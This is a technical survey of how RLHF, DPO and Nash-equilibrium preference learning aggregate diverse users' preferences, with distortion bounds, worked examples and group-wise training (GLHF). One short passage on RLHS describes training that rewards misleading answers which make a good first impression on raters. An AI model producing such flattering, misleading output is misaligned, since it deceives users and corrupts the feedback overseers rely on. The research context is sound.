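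Red can be the better choice. If each voter gets utility 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their last, red has an average utility of 0.7 and blue 0.6. RLHF trained on equal numbers of each colour then serves these voters better than the equilibrium policy, which always produces blue. The equilibrium policy has the better welfare guarantee, but it doesn't give higher average utility in every population.

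The same applies to DPO, which fits λ · log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) to the comparisons using the formula RLHF uses to fit r(x). If the policy can take any form, the best-fitting values are the same in both methods up to a constant, and Gölz and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy for the same λ. They add that IPO, trained on a fixed set of comparisons, also favours the response with the highest Borda score when there is no KL constraint.

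DPO and two-step RLHF can differ in practice because real networks cannot represent every policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO lowers the expected reward, even with unlimited data from a single Bradley-Terry model, while two-step RLHF would have raised it. What DPO learns can again depend on how often each pair appears. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods can have different optimal policies when an implicit condition of the usual derivation fails. The distortion results for RLHF therefore apply to DPO only in the idealised setting.

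### The loss without a KL constraint

As the KL penalty vanishes, RLHF puts all the probability on the response with the highest Borda score. The following population, adapted from a proof by Gölz and colleagues with β = 10, shows how poor that response can be.

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.3% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 90.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
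| Average utility | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

Response c beats b 50.2% of the time, because most users very slightly prefer it. Response a ties with b and beats c 52.0% of the time. Suppose b makes up 95% of the draws and a and c 2.5% each. The Borda scores then depend almost entirely on results against b, where c does slightly better than a, so RLHF always produces c, although a's average utility is 7.4 times c's. Always producing a would be an equilibrium policy, since no response beats it.

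The error arises in two stages, because the comparison of c with b does not show that b is nearly five times as good, and the comparison of b with a does not show a further difference. Gölz and colleagues show that, with smaller utilities for c and the best choice of the other numbers, the ratio approaches β as β grows (written (1 − o(1))β), while the equilibrium's limit approaches only β/2.

They also proved an upper limit for the Borda rule, (L/ℓ)², where L/ℓ is the factor in the equilibrium's guarantee. This grows as β². In February 2026 Alipour and Goyal proved a limit of

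β · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is exactly 2L/ℓ. The table compares these results.

| β | Equilibrium, at most | Borda, at least | Borda, at most (2025) | Borda, at most (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 4.6 | 2.35 | 3.15 | 5.51 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 17.7 | 100 | 20.0 |

The newer limit is much tighter for reliable users, but the older one is tighter when β is below about 3.8. At β = 4.6, where users err 1% of the time in the most clear-cut comparison, Borda's distortion lies between 3.15 and 4.69. At this β, RLHF guarantees at least 21% of the best average utility, compared with 43% for the equilibrium policy.

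In Alipour and Goyal's basic model, users rank all the responses, so every pair counts equally. The example above relied on very unequal draws. Alipour and Goyal remark that their limit still holds in that case, and a condensed version of their argument confirms it. Let w be the response with the highest Borda score and q the one with the highest average utility. Write AvgUtil(s) for the average utility of a response drawn from the comparison data, and imagine a worthless response that gives every user utility 0.

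1. The choice curve is never steeper than βL, so the Borda score of w exceeds that of the worthless response by at most βL · AvgUtil(w).
2. The Borda score of q exceeds that of the worthless response by at least βℓ · (AvgUtil(q) − AvgUtil(s)), because the curve lies above its chord for positive gains.
3. Since w scores at least as high as q, L · AvgUtil(w) ≥ ℓ · (AvgUtil(q) − AvgUtil(s)).
4. The average Borda score of a draw is 1/2, so w scores at least 1/2. The worthless response scores at most 1/2 − βℓ · AvgUtil(s). Together with step 1, this gives L · AvgUtil(w) ≥ ℓ · AvgUtil(s).
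5. Adding the inequalities in steps 3 and 4 gives 2L · AvgUtil(w) ≥ ℓ · AvgUtil(q).

The shares s(y) can be anything, so the limit doesn't need uniform sampling. It does need independent draws.

Unequal draws can arise unintentionally. Alipour and Goyal point out that many identical copies of b affect the Borda scores in the same way as drawing b more often. Paraphrases can have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so that paraphrases split one answer's weight. This still requires someone to choose a measure of closeness. The limit of 2L/ℓ holds for any shares, so this reweighting cannot push the Borda rule beyond it.

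### Copeland, plurality and the value of randomising

Reward-based training can also produce the Copeland rule, which picks the response that wins the most head-to-head contests. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward, and the fitted reward then ranks responses by the number of contests they win.

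Alipour and Goyal prove that Copeland's distortion has the same upper limit as Borda's, 2L/ℓ, and also approaches β for large β. A Copeland winner either beats the best response directly or beats another response that does. In the second case, the two contests give inequalities like those in steps 3 and 4.

Copeland can fail after a small change to the population above. If 0.1% of all users move from the second group to the third, b narrowly beats a, while c still beats b and a still beats c. Each response wins one contest, so Copeland has to break a three-way tie. If the tie-breaking order favours c, the rule always produces c, whose average utility is 0.010, against 0.076 for a. The equilibrium policy produces b 89% of the time, a 9% and c 2%. Its average utility is 0.050, so the ratio of a's average utility to the policy's is 1.5, compared with 7.3 for Copeland.

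Using the margins helps here, but Alipour and Goyal show that margins known to a limited precision are not enough for a deterministic rule. They build a cycle of three responses whose margins are equal after rounding. Relabelling the responses gives three populations with the same rounded margins, so the rule picks the same label in each, and in one of them that label belongs to the worst response. For large β, the average utilities are in the proportions 10 to 6 to 16/β, so the best response has about 5β/8 times the average utility of the worst. With an even lottery over the three responses, the ratio of the best average utility to the lottery's expected value is below 1.9 in all three populations. In general, every deterministic rule that uses margins of limited precision has a distortion of at least (5/8 − ε)β for any positive ε, once β is large enough.

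For large β, the best such rule has a worst-case ratio between 1.25 and 2 times the equilibrium policy's. The lower figure comes from the cycle and the upper from Copeland, which is deterministic. Randomising protects a developer who cannot tell which response in a cycle is bad, but it reduces the worst-case ratio by at most half. The reduction could be even smaller relative to rules that use exact margins. Alipour and Goyal leave open what the best deterministic rule can achieve.

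A poor choice of rule can reduce average utility much more than a lack of randomness does. Plurality picks the response that most users rank first. Suppose there are 100 responses and β is 10. One response has utility 1 for 2% of users and 0 for the rest. The other 99 responses have utility 0 for those 2% and 1 for everyone else. The 98% split their first choices among the 99 responses, so each gets about 1% of the vote. The remaining response gets about 2% and wins, with an average utility of 0.02, when any other would have given 0.98. Alipour and Goyal prove that plurality's distortion is at least roughly half of e^β or of the number of responses, whichever is smaller. If users made no errors, plurality would instead do better than Borda and Copeland. It would be about as good as a deterministic rule can be when each user's utilities add up to one, whereas Borda and Copeland would have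 unbounded distortion.

### How a KL constraint can make the loss exponential

With a KL constraint, the response with the highest reward may be out of reach, and RLHF has to choose among responses whose rewards it has estimated badly. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which the resulting loss grows exponentially with β. At β = 10 it looks like this:

| | Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
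|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common type | 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rare type | 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 0.09995 | 0.00045 | 0.99955 |

The rare type's share is 10/(10 + e^β), or about 0.00045. The reference policy produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. A KL budget of log 2 is just enough to put all the probability on either a or b. If c is improbable enough under the reference policy, no permitted policy can produce it often enough to matter. So the choice is effectively between a and b, and a is about 220 times as good.

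Suppose that nearly all the comparisons involve c. Against c, b wins 0.050% of the time, mainly because of the rare type, and a wins 0.035%, so b gets the higher reward. The gap between their rewards is 0.35, which implies that b beats a 59% of the time. Actually, a beats b 73% of the time, but this error barely affects the fit because that pair hardly ever appears in the data. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b. The equilibrium policy moves it to a, because a usually beats b. Its ratio here is close to 1, and at β = 10 it is guaranteed to be at most 5.

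The example works only if the comparison data are very unlike the reference policy's output. The reference policy produces almost only a and b, but b gets a higher reward than a only if the two together make up less than about one in 1,550 of the compared responses. If developers had drawn the responses from the reference policy, nearly every informative comparison would have been between a and b, and RLHF would have chosen a.

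The reference policy must also produce c extremely rarely. Response c is so valuable that producing it once in 1,000 attempts adds more to average utility than always producing b. If the reference policy produces c once in 10²⁰ attempts, RLHF still moves some probability to c and leaves some on a, and the ratio is only about 4.4. At one in 10⁸⁷, the ratio is about 209. A particular long response can easily be that improbable, but c stands for all the best responses together, so their combined probability would have to be that low.

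Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the comparison data and the reference policy have the same distribution. The only lower bound they know for that case is the one for Borda. Oko and colleagues have a more encouraging result that covers this case, but it requires bounded rewards.

### When the two responses in a pair are related

The results so far assume that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. If they don't, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded for any β, even without a KL constraint. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of responses, each of which narrowly beats the one before but has a lower average utility.

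Suppose three equal groups of users each get a utility of 1/3 from the first response. Each new response reduces the best-served group's utility to zero and raises the utility of each of the other two groups by a little less than half of that loss. Two of the three groups prefer the new response, so it wins more than half of its comparisons with the previous one, although total utility has fallen. At β = 10, the second response gives the groups utilities of 0, 0.47 and 0.47 and beats the first 54.5% of the time. Repeating the step lowers average utility from 0.333 to 0.315, 0.285, 0.246 and 0.216, and eventually as close to zero as we like.

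If nearly all the comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards rise at every step, and RLHF always produces the last response. The loss grows slowly, with the ratio increasing roughly as the square root of the chain's length. Training in rounds could produce such data if each round compared new responses only with those from the previous round. The equilibrium's guarantee would still hold, but distant responses would rarely be compared, so their win rates against each other would be hard to estimate.

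### Leaderboards

Public leaderboards that rank AI models by people's votes face the same problem. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, fits one Bradley-Terry score per model, so Gölz and colleagues apply their results to it by treating models as the responses and averaging utility over users and prompts. The top model could be nearly β times less useful than another, and the limits for independent draws may not apply, because the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) uses the link with the Borda rule to explain why strategic voting and the strategic entry of models can raise a model's rank. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) makes a related point in its title. But changing the formula has fairly little effect on the rankings. In *DashArena* (2026), which compares models that build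 data dashboards, average win rate and the Bradley-Terry fit ranked eight models in exactly the same order, as expected from the Borda result when models face similar opponents. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found in 1.8 million Arena votes that choices between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict, yet correcting for this barely changed the order. Neither test measured how useful the models were to their users, so a stable ranking could still place less useful models above more useful ones.

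### RLHF's record in practice

Halpern and colleagues point out that RLHF has succeeded in practice on tasks where raters largely agree, and the theory predicts no problem in such cases. If all users have the same utilities, the response with the highest Borda score is the best one, regardless of the value of β or how unequal the draws are.

The worst cases combine several unlikely conditions: a small group has a great deal at stake, everyone else is nearly indifferent, and the comparison data lean heavily towards one kind of response. The exponential example also needs a reference policy that almost never writes the best answers. That failure would also be easy to detect, because a direct comparison of a with b would show that RLHF's choice loses 73% of the time. If failures of that size were common, ordinary testing would probably have revealed them.

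Ordinary testing reveals much less about the milder failures. In the first example, RLHF always produces c and gives users less than a seventh of the average utility they could have had, but c loses to a by only 52% to 48%. With 2,000 comparisons, as in the tests of Munos and colleagues, that result would be within the margin of error of a tie. RLHF's good win rates are therefore weak evidence that it serves small groups with a lot at stake, and the same would be true of a good win rate for an NLHF model.

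## The assumptions behind the guarantee, tested one by one

At β = 4.6, the equilibrium policy is guaranteed to achieve at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. This figure assumes that people choose in a particular way, that their utilities can be added up, that the raters resemble the users, and that the developer knows the win rate of every pair. Some departures from these assumptions weaken the guarantee, while others remove it.

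### The shape of the choice curve

The proof bounds the choice curve with two straight lines: its tangent at zero and its chord out to the largest possible utility gap. Gölz and colleagues use the logistic curve only to obtain these lines. Any increasing curve F will do if it is symmetric, so that F(t) = 1 − F(−t), and concave above zero, which means that it flattens as the gap grows. The distortion is then at most

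βF′(0)/(F(β) − 1/2),

where F′(0) is the slope of the curve at zero. The population in which everything ties can be built for any such curve too, so this factor is still the best that a shared lottery based on one comparison per user can guarantee.

F(β) is the probability that a user chooses a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0. In the table it is always 99%, the value Gölz and colleagues use as an illustration.

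| Choice curve | Correct choices at a gap of 0.1 | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 54.9% | 1 |
| Normally distributed errors | 59.2% | 1.89 |
| Logistic | 61.3% | 2.34 |
| Logistic, plus 1.8% random clicks | 66.3% | 3.45 |
| No errors, plus 2% random clicks | 99% | no limit |

Users err equally often in the clearest comparison in all five cases, yet the guarantee ranges from no loss to no finite limit on the loss. It varies because users choose differently when little is at stake. If they are nearly always right about tiny gaps, a trivial preference counts as much as a strong one. In the fourth row, most of the 1% error rate comes from careless clicks, so it doesn't reveal that β is 6.9. Developers would therefore learn more about β from comparisons between responses that differ slightly in quality than from the error rate in clear-cut ones.

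The symmetry fails if raters favour whichever response they see first. Showing each pair in random order restores it, because the bias then helps each response half the time. If the bias acts like a constant added to the utility gap in a logistic curve, the average of the curves for the two orders is still concave for positive gaps as long as raters choose the first of two equally good responses less than about 79% of the time.

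Concavity fails if users cannot notice small differences. Suppose they choose at random whenever the gap in utility is 0.1 or less. If everyone gets 0.1 from x and nothing from y, the two responses tie, and a policy that always produces y is an equilibrium. The ratio is then unbounded, although users lose only 0.1.

### What real raters' choices measure

The 1% error rate behind β = 4.6 is assumed rather than measured. Brodkey and colleagues likewise chose the values of β in their simulations, from 1/2 to infinity, without fitting them to raters. Neither paper tests whether individual raters follow the Bradley-Terry model.

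The InstructGPT raters provide a weak check on β. If they all had the same utilities and every pair was equally hard, their agreement would imply a win rate of about 84%, which means that β times the utility gap is about 1.6. That fits a β of 4.6 with a gap of 0.35, but also a β of 16 with a gap of 0.1. If some of the disagreement came from real differences in their utilities, the raters were more reliable than this calculation suggests.

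PRISM asked people for scores, which makes a rough estimate of β possible. On a scale of about 100 points, the median rater gave similar responses scores at least 15 points apart more than half the time. If this gap is pure error and the scores measure utility, β is about 7.3 (log(3)/0.15), the value at which the error in a Bradley-Terry comparison exceeds 0.15 half the time. The distortion factor would then be 3.7, so the policy would guarantee 27% of the best average utility instead of 43%. The true β could well be higher, since some score gaps reflect real differences and people may judge more reliably when they see two responses side by side.

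Raters may also misjudge how useful a response will be. *RLHS* (2025) points out that they usually judge a response before they know its consequences, and that the model can influence their predictions. Training can then reward a misleading answer that makes a good first impression. *RLHS* instead simulates what happens after the interaction and collects feedback on that outcome. In its experiments, which used AI feedback in place of human feedback, the resulting models served users' underlying utility better than models trained on immediate feedback.

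If raters choose according to the utility they predict, the guarantee applies to predicted rather than true utility. Suppose the best permitted policy has a true average utility of 0.5, and the predictions for both that policy and the equilibrium policy are off by at most 0.05 on average. At β = 4.6, the guaranteed true average utility then falls from 0.21 to 0.14. The errors may be larger for the trained policy than for ordinary responses, because training favours responses that raters overestimate.

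### Users who are not equally reliable

Gölz and colleagues assume that every user has the same β, but some raters know the subject better, read more carefully or work in their first language. A short derivation shows what the guarantee covers when β differs between users.

A user's choices depend only on β multiplied by the utility gap. Let βᵢ be the value for user i, and let β_max be the largest value in the population. Now replace each user's utilities uᵢ with

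vᵢ(x) = (βᵢ/β_max) · uᵢ(x).

These rescaled utilities still lie between 0 and 1, and every user follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same parameter, β_max. The original proof therefore applies to the average of the vᵢ, which weights each user's utility in proportion to βᵢ. For example, a user with a β of 2 gets a quarter of the weight of a user with a β of 8.

Suppose half of users have a β of 8 and get utility 0.3 from response A and 0 from B. The other half have a β of 2 and get 0 from A and 1 from B. The average utility is 0.15 for A and 0.5 for B, but A wins 51.8% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always produces A. B would win 54% of comparisons if everyone had a β of 8, and 62% if everyone had a β of 2. The policy fails the second group only because its members make more errors than the first group. Removing unreliable raters from the data would make this worse by reducing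 their weight to zero.

A weaker guarantee for the unweighted average survives. The upper line in the proof has to be steep enough for the most reliable user, and the lower line flat enough for the least reliable. This gives a distortion of at most

(β_max/4)/(σ(β_min) − 1/2),

where β_min is the smallest value in the population. For values between 2 and 8 the limit is 5.25, compared with 4.00 if everyone had a β of 8. The same formula applies if a user's β changes from pair to pair, for example because long responses are harder to compare. If some users choose completely at random, β_min is zero and the limit is infinite.

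### Can one person's utility be added to another's?

The proof relies twice on utilities lying between 0 and 1. It combines the two lines into one inequality, which requires that utilities not be negative, and it fixes the end of the chord using the fact that no gap can exceed 1.

Averaging utilities requires the more controversial assumption that 0.3 means the same for one user as for another. We cannot establish this from comparisons, because a user with a β of 8 and utilities up to 0.25 makes exactly the same choices as one with a β of 2 and utilities four times as large. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether a user cares more or judges more carefully. Assuming that β is the same for everyone means assuming that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences.

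The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so such comparisons are value judgements. The usual defence of making them, associated with John Harsanyi, is that people do so constantly by imagining themselves in someone else's position, and that many of these comparisons are hard to dispute. For example, a wrong answer about a drug dose matters more to the patient than a clumsy joke does to someone passing the time. A developer who serves everyone the same policy has to trade off users' interests, and declining to compare them just leaves the weights unstated.

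One compromise is to set each user's worst response to 0 and their best to 1, which gives everyone the same stake in each prompt. The guarantee then holds if all users are equally reliable on this scale. But when both kinds of user send the same prompt, this scaling treats the patient's question and the joke as equally important. Someone who rejects all these scales can still value the equilibrium policy because no other policy beats it on average, a property defined without utilities.

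Even if utilities can be compared across users, a developer need not maximise their average. In an example adapted from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone 0.5, while another gives half of users 0.75 and the other half 0.25. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first. One objective that reflects this preference is Nash welfare, the product of users' utilities. Halpern and colleagues report that a developer cannot tell from one comparison per rater which response such an objective favours, because win rates are the same whether all users are indifferent or half prefer each response. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population, and leave fairness as an open question.

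### Distances instead of utilities

Some research on voting restricts preferences in a different way. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, place users and options in a common space and treat the distance d(x) between a user and option x as that user's cost. The user chooses x over y with probability

1/(1 + (d(x)/d(y))^θ),

where θ measures reliability. At θ = 2, a user at distance 1 from x and 2 from y chooses x 80% of the time. At distances of 10 and 20 the probability is still 80%, but at 10 and 11 it is only 55%.

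In this model, multiplying all distances by the same number changes no choices, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model it acts like a change in β. The triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour) limits distortion instead, because it prevents users' costs from varying independently.

Errors help some rules here too. At θ = 2, the Copeland rule's total cost in a large election is at most twice the lowest possible, compared with five times without errors. But errors hurt the rule that picks a randomly chosen user's favourite. Its total cost is at most three times the lowest possible without errors, while at θ = 2 its worst-case ratio grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. The Borda rule's worst-case ratio stays bounded up to θ = 2 and grows with the number of options beyond that, whereas its limit in the utility model never depends on the number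 of options.

Goyal and Sarmasarkar analyse six rules with random errors, but not the maximal lottery. Their bound for a single contest still applies when a Condorcet winner exists, because the equilibrium policy then always produces that winner. At θ = 2, the winner's cost is at most 1.41 times the lowest possible. When majorities form a cycle, their results don't bound the equilibrium's cost.

Gölz and colleagues object that modelling preferences as distances rules out ordinary combinations of tastes. If one user is close to both x and y, and a second user is close to x, the second must be fairly close to y. If those first three distances are each 0.1, the second user can be at most 0.3 from y. This may be reasonable for political parties on a left-right scale, but it is much less plausible for a language model's answers, where one user may like both a blunt reply and a gentle one while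 another can only stand the blunt one.

### Raters who differ from users

The proof assumes that the win rates in the data match those of the population the policy will serve. If the raters come from a different population, the guarantee applies to the raters.

Suppose 80% of raters are native English speakers, but only 60% of users are. Matching the raters to the users would require replacing a fifth of the raters, so the win rate between any two policies can differ by up to 20 percentage points between the two populations. The equilibrium policy could then win as little as 30% of the time among users against the best permitted policy. At β = 4.6, this lowers the guaranteed average utility by up to 4 · 0.2/4.6, or 0.17. If the best permitted policy has an average utility of 0.5, the guarantee falls from 0.21 to 0.04.

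Developers who know each group's share of raters and of users can correct for the mismatch by giving comparisons from the underrepresented group a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 0.75. This reduces the effective sample size by about a fifth. It restores the guarantee only if the raters in each group resemble the users in that group, which is doubtful when all the raters are paid contractors following the same instructions.

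Even an unbiased team of raters gives imprecise win rates if it is small. With 40 raters, about as many as worked on InstructGPT, each win rate has a standard error of up to eight percentage points, however many comparisons each rater makes. If a language model replaces the raters, the guarantee covers the utilities implied by that model's choices, so its relevance to users depends on how closely those utilities match their own.

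### From one prompt to many

Gölz and colleagues analyse each prompt separately, but the inequality at the centre of their proof holds for every user on every prompt, so it also holds for averages over prompts. If no policy that a network can represent beats the trained policy on average, the trained policy gets at least the usual share of the best representable policy's utility, averaged over users and prompts. The trained policy may still do badly on particular prompts.

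The guarantee also requires β to be the same on every prompt. If raters are less reliable on technical questions, those questions count for less, just as unreliable users do. The resulting policy could then neglect the prompts that are hardest to judge.

The larger gap in the theory concerns the win rates, because most prompts that users send and most responses will never appear in the comparison data. Halpern and colleagues point out that a trained model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and new people at once. If the preference model overestimates the trained policy's win rate against the best permitted policy by five percentage points on average, the guaranteed average utility at β = 4.6 falls by 4 · 0.05/4.6, or about 0.04.

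The guarantee depends on the preference model's error when comparing the trained policy's responses with those of the best permitted policy. Average error on ordinary test data doesn't measure this, and nobody knows what the best permitted policy is. Training also selects responses that the preference model rates highly, including those it overrates. Fresh human comparisons between the trained policy and other strong policies would help to detect such errors, but they cannot rule out a better untested policy.

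Generalisation can even override unanimous preferences. Suppose everyone prefers a thorough answer of 1,000 words to a concise one of 100, and the concise one to a padded one of 200. A reward model that uses only length would learn that longer is better, because the longer answer wins the two comparisons with the largest differences in length. It would then rank the padded answer above the concise one, contrary to every rater. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that this can happen with many ways of fitting a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and with some richer reward models. These proofs concern reward models, but a preference model also uses one set of parameters for all its predictions, so it could make the same kind of error.

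### When users mostly agree

The bound on shortfalls by Brodkey and colleagues, which improves when users agree, can also be written as a limit on the loss in average utility. Let R be the average utility that users would get if each received their own favourite response, minus the average utility of the best permitted policy q. If the trained policy π has exploitability ε, then

AvgUtil(q) − AvgUtil(π) ≤ (L/ℓ − 1) · R + ε/(2βℓ).

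R measures how far a single lottery falls short of pleasing everyone. The table assumes β is 4.6, ε is zero and the best permitted policy has an average utility of 0.6.

| R | Guaranteed average utility from the agreement bound | From the distortion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The agreement bound is better than the original whenever R is less than ℓ/L times the best permitted policy's average utility, here 0.26. But it is more sensitive to incomplete training. An exploitability of 0.02 can weaken the agreement bound by 0.020, but the original by only 0.009.

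Brodkey and colleagues divide R into two parts, one due to disagreement and one due to the KL constraint. Identical users therefore lose nothing if the policy is allowed to always produce their favourite response. If a restriction prevents this, they can still lose a little welfare, as in the earlier example with a weak, a middling and a strong response.

Their second experiment suggests that ordinary disagreement may produce much less distortion than the worst case. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. Brodkey and colleagues combined these ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents and simulated their comparisons. The NLHF lottery's highest distortion in any group tested averaged 1.32 at β = 4, where the theoretical limit is 2.07, and 1.36 when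 choices contained no errors. A lottery that gave all six answers equal probability reached 1.74, partly because two of the answers were wrong. This makes it a harder test than the one with four coffees. But 16 personas played by one model probably disagree less than real users do, and few people would choose a wrong explanation of the sky's colour. A question that divides users by their values would test the guarantee better.

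## Serving different lotteries to different users

If users want opposite things, even the best shared lottery serves them badly. In a simple example from Brodkey and colleagues, half of users get utility 1 from response x and 0 from y, and the other half get the reverse. A lottery that produces x with probability q gives the first half an average utility of q and the second half 1 − q, so the average over everyone is 1/2 whatever q is. A policy that conditions on which half a user belongs to can give everyone their favourite, which raises the average to 1.

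Better data would not close this gap, because a developer who knew every user's utilities exactly would still get only 1/2 from a shared lottery. But a developer could serve different lotteries to different groups of users, based on information that an assistant with user accounts often has, such as custom instructions, settings or a memory of earlier conversations.

The welfare guarantee for a shared lottery also doesn't protect any particular group. In the earlier 51 to 49 split, always producing x can be the best shared lottery for the population and still give the 49% zero utility. Its distortion for that group, measured against the best lottery for them alone, is then infinite.

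### Why overlapping groups are harder

If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF separately in each. Each group's equilibrium policy then has the usual guarantee relative to the best lottery for that group. If the groups cover everyone, the guarantee also holds for the whole population.

Serving each group its own equilibrium lottery fails when groups overlap. Suppose 60 older non-experts prefer coffee A, while 40 older experts and 40 younger experts prefer coffee B, and nobody makes errors. The equilibrium is always A for older users, by 60 to 40, and always B for experts. An older expert belongs to both groups but can receive only one lottery. If age takes priority, half of the experts get A although all of them prefer B, and a rival policy that always serves B wins 75% of comparisons among experts. Giving expertise priority works here, but it would fail older users in the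 same way if the two groups' preferences were swapped.

The developer could instead treat every combination of memberships as a separate group. These combinations don't overlap, and serving each one well also serves every original group well. However, K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations. With 20 groups that is more than a million, and most would contain too few users to estimate win rates.

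### How GLHF works

Brodkey and colleagues' method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. All the lotteries start at the reference policy and all the weights start equal. Training then takes one comparison from each user:

1. GLHF averages the lotteries of all the groups that contain the user. Each group's share of this average is proportional to its weight times its current learning rate.
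2. It draws one response from the combined lottery and another at random from the remaining responses, and the user chooses between them.
3. It scores the two responses. If the combined lottery gives the winner probability π(w) and the loser π(l), the winner scores π(l)/(π(w) + π(l)) and the loser scores −π(w)/(π(w) + π(l)). All other responses score zero.
4. For each group that contains the user, it multiplies the weight by 1 plus the learning rate times the average score of that group's lottery.
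5. It shifts each of these lotteries towards the winner with a multiplicative weights update, and moves the result back inside the KL budget if necessary.

Groups that don't contain the user stay unchanged. Each group's learning rate falls as the group accumulates comparisons. The updates also include a small correction, which the example below omits.

Suppose a user is both older and an expert. The older users' lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the experts' lottery gives them 20%, 60% and 20%. With equal weights and learning rates, the combined lottery is 45%, 40% and 15%. GLHF draws A and B, and the user chooses B. B scores 0.53 and A scores −0.47, so the average score is −0.22 for the older users' lottery and 0.22 for the experts'. With a learning rate of 0.5 for the weights, the experts' share of the next such user's lottery rises from 50% to 56%. With a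 learning rate of 1 for the lotteries, the probability of B rises from 20% to 39% in the older users' lottery and from 60% to 76% in the experts'.

The final policy is the average of all the policies from training. To serve a new user, the developer picks a training round at random and uses that round's combined lottery for the user's groups. Storing every round is practical because each consists of K weights and K short lists of probabilities rather than a copy of a language model.

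The scores in step 3 make the combined lottery's average score zero. In step 4, some weights therefore rise by as much as others fall, and the total weight hardly changes over training. If one group's lottery kept scoring well above zero, its weight would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible. So no group's lottery can do much better for the group's members than the lotteries they receive. Step 5 ensures that each group's lottery does nearly as well for its members as any fixed lottery would have. Therefore, no permitted lottery has a large average margin over the final policy within any group.

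### The guarantee for every group

Let m be the number of responses, n the number of training users and n_k the number expected to belong to group k. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the exploitability within every group is at most

8√((m − 1)H/n_k) + 8(m − 1)H/n_k,

where H = τ + log(2K/δ) + log(K(1 + ½ log(n + 1))), and the last term counts as 1 if it is smaller. The limits hold for all groups at once, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the groups' sizes or β. The table gives the limit for ten responses, a KL budget of 0.5, a million users and 95% confidence.

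| Group's share of users | With 10 groups | With 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.87 | no guarantee |

Adding groups loosens the limit only slightly because K, the number of groups, appears only inside logarithms. Small groups are the main difficulty. If a group's share of users is a tenth as large, the total number of users must be ten times as large to give that group the same limit.

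The earlier welfare bound for a policy that stops short of the equilibrium also holds within each group, relative to the best permitted lottery for that group. With ten groups and β = 4, stopping short lowers average utility by at most 0.13 for a group of 10% in the table. As the number of users grows, this loss approaches zero and the bound on every group's distortion approaches L/ℓ, the same factor as before.

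This factor cannot improve if the groups are unrelated to preferences. Suppose every response ties in the whole population, and a developer groups users by whether their birthday falls on an odd or even date. Both groups then contain the same mix of users, and every comparison is still a coin toss. Averaging the lotteries that a group's members receive gives a single lottery with the same average utility, so the limit for shared lotteries applies. The factor can improve a lot if the groups do predict preferences. The two opposed halves at the start have a combined distortion of 1/2 when each gets its favourite. By the agreement bound, a group's distortion is close to 1 if its members share a favourite that the policy is allowed to produce every time.

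Guarantees for overlapping groups don't necessarily hold for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues describe three equally common types of user who all get utility 1 from A and 0 from B. One group contains types 1 and 2, and another contains types 2 and 3. A policy that serves A only to type 2 has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 overall, because type 2 counts towards both groups. A developer can get a population-wide guarantee by including everyone as an additional group.

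### Coffee drinkers and personas

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the same data they used to measure NLHF's distortion, which were coffee ratings and explanations of why the sky is blue. The coffee study had six groups: everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise at 4 or below, parents, and people who work from home. The simulated choices contained no errors, and the KL budget was 0.5. The table gives the highest distortion in any group, averaged over many training runs.

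| | Coffees | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform lottery | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The second row shows that the improvement comes from using the groups and not from other differences between the algorithms. The improvement also persisted with random errors. At β = 4, GLHF scored 1.09 on the coffees and 1.06 on the explanations, against 1.27 and 1.32 for NLHF. A version that compared random pairs instead of choosing them during training scored about 1.10 on both.

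In the coffee experiment, both methods that learned one lottery for everyone did worse than no training on this measure. They raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups. In a separate sample of raters, the pairwise preferences of older people, women and less expert drinkers correlated negatively with the population's. Training moved the shared lottery towards coffees that were popular overall, and away from those these groups liked. When Brodkey and colleagues raised the KL budget, NLHF's distortion fell for the whole population but rose for these three groups. GLHF's highest distortion fell from 1.11 to 1.07 over the same range of budgets.

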